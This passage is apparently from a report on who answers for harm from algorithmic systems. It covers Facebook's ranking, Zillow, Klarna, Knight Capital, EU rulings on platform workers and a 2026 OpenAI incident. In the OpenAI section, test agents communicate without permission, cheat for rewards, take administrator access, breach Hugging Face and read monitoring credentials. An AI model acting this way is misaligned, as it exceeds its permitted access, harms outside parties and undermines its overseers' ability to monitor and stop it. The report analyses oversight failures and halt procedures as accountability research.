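- It had been giving live video up to 600 times the weight of other posts, and capped this at 60 times after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, as *How Facebook Fills the Feed* describes.
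- In August 2021, it announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

Facebook also cut scores by 50% to 90% for posts it considered harmful, but a post could collect points without limit. A post with 100,000 points would keep 10,000 after a 90% cut and still rank far above an ordinary post with 1,000.

The algorithm did what the score rewarded, so the choice of score was a management decision. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. That makes the original mistake easier to forgive than the delay, because the excuse became weaker with every memo. Zuckerberg had set the objective and could refuse a change to the reward, so he had the formal authority and much of the real authority that Dunne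 and Wolski divide at Northmoor. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is a fair answer to people who blame Facebook for political polarisation, but it does not explain why the company kept rewarding posts that its own researchers thought were making the feed worse.

### What juries and courts decided in 2026

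In the American cases that led to the 2026 verdicts on engagement-driven design, lawyers for young users concentrated on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, a feed that never ends. They did so because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. The verdicts were not about the 2018 ranking change.

In March, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and Google, which owns YouTube, said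 it would too. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would also appeal that verdict.

Meta settled a larger case in August, eight days into a trial brought by four states. It agreed to pay more than 50 attorneys general up to about $17 billion but admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The terms still needed court approval. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day, would not see like counts, and could choose a feed without algorithmic personalisation. An independent auditor would have extensive access to information and the right to take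 concerns to the attorneys general.

By the end of October, Meta had also settled with both teenagers in the second Los Angeles trial, which left Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) adds that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta that month to pay $25 billion in a separate case, after a jury found that the company had misled users about privacy and hate speech. The penalty was for what Meta told users, so it is not a judgement on engagement-driven design. Meta said it would appeal.

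The Los Angeles verdict shows that a jury will hold a company liable for features that encourage compulsive use. It is harder to hold a company liable for a ranking formula, because choosing which posts to show is closer to the content that the law protects. The settlement would directly change how posts are ranked, but only for teenagers who choose the other feed. Its auditor would come close to what Bovens means by a forum, as an outsider who could question the company and report its answers to officials with the power to act. The penalties fall on Meta as a company and do not establish which of its executives or engineers deserve blame.

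### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell. The business, Zillow Offers, relied on an algorithm to estimate what houses were worth. On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it was closing Zillow Offers. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed the unpredictability of house prices, which he said "far exceeds what we anticipated".

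Investors who sued Zillow give a different explanation. *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) summarises their allegations, which the court has not found to be true. They say Zillow had a target of buying 5,000 houses a month and was falling behind its competitors. It started a programme called Project Ketchup, in which purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in a quarter. The investors allege that Zillow publicly credited better pricing models and strong demand, without mentioning the raised offers.

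Project Ketchup also cut the amount of work Zillow gave contractors and the rates it paid them, and many turned down its jobs. Unrenovated houses piled up, which cost money and left Zillow exposed if prices fell. In the third quarter, it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The purchases were still only about two-thirds of its target, equivalent to 15,000 a quarter. CBS News' *Zillow to lay off 25% of its workforce and shutter house-flipping service* reports that in September, seven weeks before the closure, the chief operating officer predicted that the service would eventually be open to more than half of all homes.

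By a rough calculation, the increases could account for most of the loss if managers often added the full 7%. In their complaint, the investors cite a plan to sell about 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, and put the total write-down at up to $569 million on nearly 18,000 houses, or about $32,000 each. An increase of 7% on a $400,000 house is $28,000. The court's summary does not give the average increase, so the true share may be much smaller.

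Even by Barton's account, the algorithm was only partly to blame. Every forecast has errors, and executives decided how many houses to buy based on this one. Overestimates also hurt a buyer more than underestimates, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, and buying faster makes this worse. If the investors are right, Zillow's managers added to the risk by overruling the algorithm to raise offers. A human override, often proposed as a safeguard against faulty software, protects a firm only if the person using it has a reason to be careful, and these managers were trying to meet a purchase target.

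About a quarter of Zillow's more than 6,400 employees lost their jobs in the closure, and most of them presumably had no say in the target or the offers. The people who did may still have to explain themselves in court. An appeals court let the investors sue as a group and refused in January 2026 to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Rehearing Denial Spurs High Court Question* (2026). Zillow petitioned the Supreme Court in June (Zillow Group, 2026). The arguments so far have been about whether the investors can sue together, so whether Zillow misled anyone is still undecided.

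### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, was among the first firms to work with OpenAI. In 2023 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said he wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", and the company stopped hiring for more than a year while it developed its use of AI, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). He said that within a month Klarna's chatbot was handling two-thirds of customer service conversations and doing the work of 700 employees, according to TechSpot.

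thom.eu also reports that the time taken to resolve a problem fell from 11 minutes to under 2, repeat enquiries fell by 25%, customer satisfaction equalled that of human agents, and profit was projected to improve by $40 million in 2024.

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always speak to a human. It was testing an arrangement in which agents log in and work remotely, which PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes as "Uber-type". Klarna hoped these remote agents would eventually replace the few thousand agents it outsourced.

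This was not a retreat from AI, though many reports treated it as one. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna would still not replace most employees who left. Siemiatkowski soon clarified his remarks, as March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*.

Lower quality is hard to reconcile with equal satisfaction and fewer repeat enquiries. Northmoor could reasonably adopt both measures to catch its own stalling agent, yet Klarna seems to have had no warning from either. The averages may have hidden the difficult cases. Suppose 80% of customers were satisfied before a chatbot arrived. If it raises satisfaction to 85% among the 90 customers in every 100 with simple questions, and lowers it to 35% among the 10 with hard ones, the average is still 80%. Or Siemiatkowski may partly have been reassuring customers who dislike chatbots. He called the human option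 important "from a brand perspective", and the reports give no figures for the decline in quality.

By Siemiatkowski's own account, management was almost entirely at fault. Klarna chose the chatbot because it was cheap and fast, and its mistake was to give those advantages too much weight. Changing the chatbot's training would not have corrected that. Siemiatkowski is the only executive in the five cases who publicly criticised the objective itself, though he did so in an interview, where he could decide how much to explain.

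### What the records leave out

Several of the board's questions have no published answer:

| Case | Who set the objective | Who changed the reward or rule | What looked good | Who objected | Who reversed course | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI, in its Model Spec | Not named | Offline tests and user trial | Some expert testers | OpenAI, within days | The company, in its own account |
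| Composer | Cursor | Cursor's engineers | Edits kept, fewer complaints | Nobody on record | The same engineers | Four engineers, in a research post |
| Facebook's feed | Zuckerberg | Not named, but Zuckerberg could refuse changes | Comments and daily users | Data scientists, BuzzFeed, political parties | Facebook, in part, by 2021 | Nobody in court for this change |
| Zillow Offers | Zillow's management | Purchasing managers, allegedly | Number of houses bought | Nobody inside on record | Zillow's management | Undecided; investors are suing |
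| Klarna's chatbot | Siemiatkowski | Not published | Speed, cost and satisfaction | Nobody on record | Siemiatkowski | Siemiatkowski, in interviews |

People may have objected even in the cases marked "nobody on record". OpenAI and Cursor wrote the main accounts of their own cases, and Klarna's comes from press interviews with its chief executive. A firm has little reason to report that an employee predicted the problem. The warnings at Facebook are known because journalists obtained internal documents and reported the newsworthy ones. The best evidence against Zillow comes from people seeking damages from it. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed its testers' unease, but it also decided how much to disclose about the people who overruled them.

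Successful launches leave even less evidence, because nobody investigates them. Suppose a company's testers feel uneasy about 20 of its next 100 launches, managers overrule them every time, and 2 of the 20 go badly. Eighteen of the warnings are false alarms, but the company investigates only the 2 bad launches, so the testers seem to have been right every time. Whether managers should have listened depends on what the company would have lost by delaying the 18 good launches, compared with the harm from the 2 bad ones. Investigators who look only at the bad launches cannot estimate the loss from those delays.

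These records also leave out harm that no one noticed. Users recognised GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was obvious, but a slightly flattering model might have kept its good ratings and stayed in use. A firm can fill some of these gaps in its own records by noting every warning raised before a launch, who overruled it and how the launch turned out, even if it went well.

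## Case records: who could have stopped the system

A log of overruled warnings prevents harm only if somebody who reads it can stop the system. Stopping sounds like a single act, but it has five parts, and a firm can have four of them and still fail:

- Noticing: somebody sees the problem and recognises that it is serious.
- The right to stop: somebody has the authority to order a halt.
- A working means: there is a switch, a procedure or an earlier version that halts the system fast enough to matter.
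- Knowing what stopping will break: somebody knows who depends on the system and what a partial halt would do.
- Deciding when to restart: somebody judges whether the cause of the problem has gone.

Northmoor has the first three parts, but they are split among Siddiqui, Dunne, Wolski and Larkfield. Nobody there had worked out who would answer customers while the agent was off, or who would approve turning it back on. Even OpenAI, which had an earlier version of GPT-4o ready, needed about 24 hours to restore it.

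### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its case shows what happens when a firm can see a fault but has no prepared way to stop it. The case has no bearing on rewards, because Knight's software did not learn. The main record is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

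Knight's order router took customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders for the exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router so customers could use a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

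The missed server still held the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped Power Peg from sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight moved the counter to another part of the software in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. On 1 August, orders with that flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it.

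In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million trades. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had a chance to notice the fault before trading began. Between 8:01 and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Anyone who read them might not have understood an error about a function unused for nine years, but the error would have been a good reason to check the servers.

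Once the market opened, senior staff quickly saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The monitoring tool did not display the limits, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in about a second, which was too fast for any manager to react but not for an automatic limit. Such a control was feasible, since according to the order, one of Knight's trading groups has automatic shutdowns for certain strategies.

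Knight also had no procedure for halting the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left the old code on all eight servers, so more orders activated Power Peg. Going back to the earlier version made the problem worse because the fault was in that version, though doing so is often sensible when new software fails, and it worked for GPT-4o.

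Disconnecting the router first would have capped the loss while staff looked for the cause, but it would also have interrupted customers' orders, and the router handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares. Engineers who have to weigh the loss against the interruption for the first time during a failure are likely to try a repair, because it seems to avoid the interruption.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its trading loss, in the agency's first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets. The order is against the company and does not name the technician. According to the SEC, a simple second check could have prevented the event, so the missing procedure matters more than the technician's mistake.

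In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed an annual certificate that was supposed to confirm that the firm's controls complied with the rule. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and did not notice the difference. Better wording would not have helped much, because the reviews behind the certificate did not cover whether the router might malfunction. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data in live trading. The firm corrected that system without considering whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

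### OpenAI's decisions, May to July 2026

Knight had 45 minutes to act after the market opened, while OpenAI had several weeks between the first signs of trouble and the break-in at Hugging Face. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

| Date | What had happened | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No shutdown |
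| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in a cybersecurity test that were using the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and repaired it |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
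| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | None, because OpenAI had not noticed |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the test and blocked new runs |
| 23 July | Staff reported that all work with the research model's family had shut down | OpenAI locked away the weights |
| 25 July | The investigation continued | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
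| 29 July | Staff found another saved version still running | OpenAI shut it down |

By the end of June, different groups of OpenAI staff had seen the message board, the internet access and the suspicious network activity. Yet OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. What staff knew had not reached the people who could act on all of it.

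OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the June test could continue. They may have seen such events before. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). OpenAI had shut down another internal system after finding that it had left its test environment, so the company could stop a system when somebody judged the problem serious enough. It is also unclear from the word "advised" whether the on-call staff could have stopped the test themselves or could only give advice.

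Stopping the test in June would have disrupted little. No customer depended on it, whereas Knight's customers were waiting for their trades. The main drawback would have been delay, including delay to the measurements OpenAI uses to decide what safeguards a new model needs. Those measurements matter because a company that never tests for dangerous abilities will not know when it has built them, but a pause of a few days would probably have been acceptable.

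The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend than the advice in June. By then, staff knew that agents had taken administrator access to an internal service. They spent two days repairing the service, but the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the message board and the internet access were available. Within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to this model. Training then reinforced these attempts, which may have contributed to what the agents did in July.

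Delay is therefore more dangerous with an adaptive system than with Knight's router. The router would have the same fault after another week of running, but a model that kept training for that week may have learned to exploit the fault. Before a restart, somebody has to examine both what the model has learned and the environment it will run in. Similarly, Wolski could not fix Northmoor's agent by restoring its weights and leaving its notes unchanged.

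### How long the halt took

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had entered its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own storage, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

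OpenAI has since given responders 30 minutes to show that an alert in the most severe category is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. If this rule had applied on 19 July, and staff had responded immediately and put the alert in that category, the test would have paused by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets. The rule might not have covered this alert, however, because the alert came from a security tool and OpenAI describes the rule in connection with software that reads the models' written reasoning.

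In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert leads to a pause unless staff can show that the alert is harmless. This will cause more needless pauses. If one severe alert in 20 is real and staff can dismiss half of the other 19 in time, there will be nine or ten needless pauses for every necessary one. That is probably worthwhile for an internal test, but a hospital or a broker might need a rule that restricts the system before halting it. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems, which is close to the control that Knight's account limit lacked.

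The final steps took even longer. Staff reported on 23 July that all work with the model family had stopped, but six days later they found another version running. It carried little traffic, and OpenAI does not report any harm from it. To confirm that a model has stopped, an organisation needs a complete list of where it is running. Practitioners who govern AI agents in large organisations want a register for the same reason.

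### Who had the right to stop

OpenAI plans to "clarify decision rights" over pausing work, isolating systems and approving a restart, which suggests that these rights were unclear before. The published plan does not name the people or posts that will make these decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of safety leaders from across the company, assesses the safeguards and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. A separate committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security.

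How OpenAI has divided this work since July is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. With or without a team called Preparedness, this arrangement could work if Jain can halt a run or quickly reach somebody who can.

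According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the incident to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, adds that OpenAI introduced no further controls, according to the two employees. Staff also said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, make many daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, is not deeply involved. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

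The warning was about a gap in monitoring that later mattered in the Hugging Face breach. The employee who spoke to Booth said staff carefully monitor agents on OpenAI's coding platform, but models under evaluation run on a separate system without monitoring by default. OpenAI confirms that the software that reads models' reasoning was not running during these tests. It estimates the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. As far as the reporting shows, the two employees did not predict the break-in, and executives at a large company receive many warnings. But the reported answer was about the release date and did not address whether the monitoring was adequate.

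The executives could have made problems easier to notice, but they had a schedule to keep. This is Kerr's problem of rewarding one thing while hoping for another, and it also affects whether executives use their right to stop a system. Every pause, even for a false alarm, makes it harder for the executive responsible for a release date to meet it, while the harm from continuing may fall on another company.

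### Misaligned models or management decisions

OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to the models' behaviour and gaps in its safeguards. It identifies four kinds of misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developers did not intend): cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI also acknowledges that the tests lacked safeguards it uses in its products, and that it escalated early warnings badly.

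Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to this emphasis. They argue as follows:

- A model's outputs result from processes and decisions by people, and do not reflect any independent intent.
- OpenAI's decision-makers set the goals and the limits, and the company's own dates show several occasions when staff knew of a problem and the work continued.
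- An investigation that starts from the model's behaviour makes the incident look new and unforeseeable, which is the company's best defence.
- Investigators should therefore start with who decided what, and treat the incident as a failure of ordinary safeguards.

They count 64 days from the first observation on 26 May to the last shutdown on 29 July.

The two accounts disagree very little about what happened, because Nguyen and colleagues take most of their dates from OpenAI. Even in OpenAI's explanation of the models' behaviour, people chose to include tasks that might have no solution, let agents reason about them at great length, and run the tests without the usual monitoring. OpenAI could not have known which company its agents would attack, but it could decide whether the tests ran, which is control over the risk by Himmelreich's standard.

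Nguyen and colleagues overstate some of their claims. They say staff had "overridden" the June alert, which suggests that somebody disregarded a clear warning, but OpenAI's report shows only that responders investigated and judged that the test could continue. Nguyen and colleagues also see no evidence that the agents were beyond control. The halt that began on 19 July worked, which supports them, but agents that can read a monitoring tool's credentials might be able to interfere with the next attempt to stop them.

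Prevention also requires studying the models' behaviour. According to OpenAI, some agents read the message board and refused to take part, although they were working in similar conditions to those that joined in. Management decisions do not explain this difference, which OpenAI needs to understand to train safer models. Explaining it would not show who approved the restart on 7 July.

The independent evidence so far covers mostly the models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the models' behaviour. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, METR states in its report that it did not cover how effective the safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation were. Outsiders therefore depend largely on a company account to learn who knew what and who decided, and that account refers to "on-call response staff" and "leaders" without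 naming anyone. The on-call staff could become a moral crumple zone, because their advice is the most specific human decision in the record. To judge them fairly, an investigator would need to know what they had seen, whether anyone had told them about the events in May, and whether they had the authority to stop the test.

### The three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, sets out the competing explanations:

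| Who | Explanation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The three mishandled sensitive information and broke company policy; it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident |
| Korbak | OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he says was his job |
| Wang | OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email; she says the company had given her access for recruiting and did not act on her request to remove it |

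The three fired employees allege that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has repeatedly denied this but has not published the specific violations it alleges, so an outsider cannot tell who is right. Nguyen and colleagues call it "telling" that OpenAI dismissed researchers who had raised alarms, but this assumes that the researchers were dismissed for raising them, which OpenAI disputes.

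Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make problems less likely to be noticed. In a joint letter, the three say that current employees are now "afraid to speak". They have an interest in saying so, but the effect is plausible. An employee who sees a contact for outside auditors dismissed, and does not know which rule he broke, may share less with auditors. OpenAI could reduce that fear, without publishing personal details, by telling staff exactly what they may share with outside assessors.

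### The official investigations

According to Nguyen and colleagues, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida were conducting inquiries by 3 November 2026. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama had sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents.

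Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September about new evidence of a larger campaign by the agents to evade safeguards, and about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. He referred to "rogue operations", the kind of language Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to avoid. The wording did little harm here because the complaint about auditing is about the company's conduct.

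These inquiries could fill the largest gap in the record, because investigators with subpoenas can ask for the messages behind the June advice and the July restart and question the people who wrote them. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, though Booth reports that no law required it to. Without that disclosure, investigators might have known about the break-in at Hugging Face but not about the decisions that preceded it.

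OpenAI stopped more of its work later in the year. By the end of September, it had paused training its most advanced models and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Senior people can evidently halt even expensive work when they are convinced. But these pauses followed months of public attention, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if someone raised an alert quietly inside the company.

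### Outside assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let outside assessors work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The dismissed OpenAI staff had feared that their company would stop working with METR. In November, however, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as an embedded assessor, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

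These powers let the assessors look and report. It is not established that any of them can halt a training run or a test, so a board should not count on it. The comparison with bank examiners therefore overstates the assessors' power, because an examiner works for a regulator that can give a bank orders. In Bovens's terms, the assessors can question the company and pass judgement, but any consequences must come from others, such as the company's board, its customers or a government.

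There is a good argument for not giving outside assessors the power to halt the system, as there is for internal auditors. An assessor who had approved the restart on 7 July could not have reviewed it independently. Assessors might also stop the system too often, since the company would bear the cost of the delay.

But published reports come too late to replace the power to stop a system. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems within a week of the restart, and METR and Redwood published their findings 44 days after the intrusion ended. Assessors are better placed to test the arrangements for stopping a run beforehand, for example by raising a mock alert at night and timing how long the halt takes. If they find a real emergency, they need to know whom to call, and that person needs the authority to stop the run.

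## Court rulings and laws on algorithmic management

When an algorithm suspends a worker, the worker also needs to reach somebody with the authority to reverse the decision. Since 2019, delivery riders and drivers in Europe have taken this problem to courts and regulators. Companies replied that their software treated everybody alike, that an employee had checked its decisions, or that the formula was a trade secret, but most of these defences failed.

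### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

Deliveroo's Italian company let riders book shifts in advance. An algorithm called Frank scored each rider on reliability and participation, and riders with higher scores chose their shifts first, according to IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020). Vice's *Court rules Deliveroo used discriminatory algorithm* adds that riders lost reliability if they failed to cancel a shift at least 24 hours before it started. If the score were a simple attendance rate, a rider who missed two of 20 booked shifts because she woke up with a fever would score 90%, the same as a rider who missed two because she overslept.

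The Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* records that three unions sued Deliveroo in December 2019 under an Italian decree against discrimination at work. On 31 December 2020, Judge Chiara Zompì held that a rule that treats all absences alike can discriminate, because Deliveroo's rule penalised riders who had a legally protected reason for not working, such as illness or a strike. She noted that Deliveroo made exceptions for a few causes, including faults in its own platform, so it had chosen to ignore the others. She ordered the company to pay the unions €50,000.

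*Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021), an article in an Italian labour law journal, calls the Italian ruling against Deliveroo probably the first European decision on algorithmic discrimination. Wray, in *Italian Union Hails Court Victory over ‘Discriminatory’ Deliveroo Algorithm*, quotes a union official who called Frank, Deliveroo's algorithm, "blind and therefore indifferent" to riders' needs. The judge was harder on the company, treating this blindness as a management decision.

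Deliveroo replied that the judgment concerned a "historic" booking model that it no longer used (Lomas, *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*). Courts will hear this reply more often in cases about adaptive systems. The Bologna case took a year, and in that time Larkfield would retrain Northmoor's agent about 50 times, so a judge could examine the version that did the harm only if somebody had saved it.

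In a Milan case about social security contributions, Deliveroo argued that its rider score affected only the order in which riders booked shifts, and did not assign work or judge its quality. Eurofound's *Deliveroo vs INPS* reports that the court ruled largely against the company. The distinction matters little to the lowest-ranked riders, because they can choose only from the shifts left by others.

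### The Foodinho decisions

The Bologna unions had to prove discrimination. Workers can also challenge automated decisions under data protection law, which restricts such decisions even when they don't discriminate. The GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the company must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

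Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied these rules to Foodinho, the company that runs Glovo's deliveries in Italy. Foodinho scored riders partly on feedback from customers and restaurants, and the score affected their access to work. In 2021, the Garante found that Foodinho had not properly explained the system, had not ensured that its results were accurate, and had given riders no adequate way to contest them. It fined the company €2.6 million and ordered it to correct these failures and to prevent discriminatory use of the ratings.

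The second decision, in November 2024, followed a rider's death in a road accident during a delivery. After he died, the platform sent him a standard message saying that it had deactivated his account. The Garante again examined the safeguards that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, and found that riders did not have them. It also found that the app had sent riders' locations to other companies, even when the riders were not working. The Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders, ordered further changes and banned it from using facial recognition to identify riders.

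Three years after the first order, Foodinho's riders still had no proper way to contest an automated decision, which suggests that ordering a company to change its system achieves little unless somebody checks that it has complied.

### When human review is only symbolic

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' cases against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Uber had deactivated several drivers after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber argued that these decisions were not solely automated because employees had reviewed them. The court had to decide whether those reviews were enough to exempt them from the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions.

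Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court found Uber's human reviews were "only a symbolic act". The test, set out in guidance from European data protection authorities, is whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant information. Uber had not shown what qualifications its reviewers had, and the drivers had no chance to talk to them. Northmoor's reviewer, who has one minute for each closure, would probably fail this test too.

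The court required Uber to explain the decisions and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold relevant information. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply.

The Ola case concerned scores that drivers could not see. Ola's software estimated how likely each driver was to commit fraud and built a profile of each driver's earnings, which it used when allocating work. The court held that the drivers were entitled to an explanation of this processing and ordered Ola to provide one.

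In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the company must explain, in a form the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A platform can therefore withhold some details from its workers, but it cannot decide alone which ones.

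### Uber's €825 million fine

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, of €824,990,000. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes it as the second-largest fine under European privacy law. The case began in 2020, when more than 170 French drivers complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, through a human rights association. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

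Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers it flagged for possible fraud, for example because they had taken unnecessary detours. It also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch data protection authority examined whether these decisions were solely automated and found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the process. The authority fined Uber EUR 824,990,000. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

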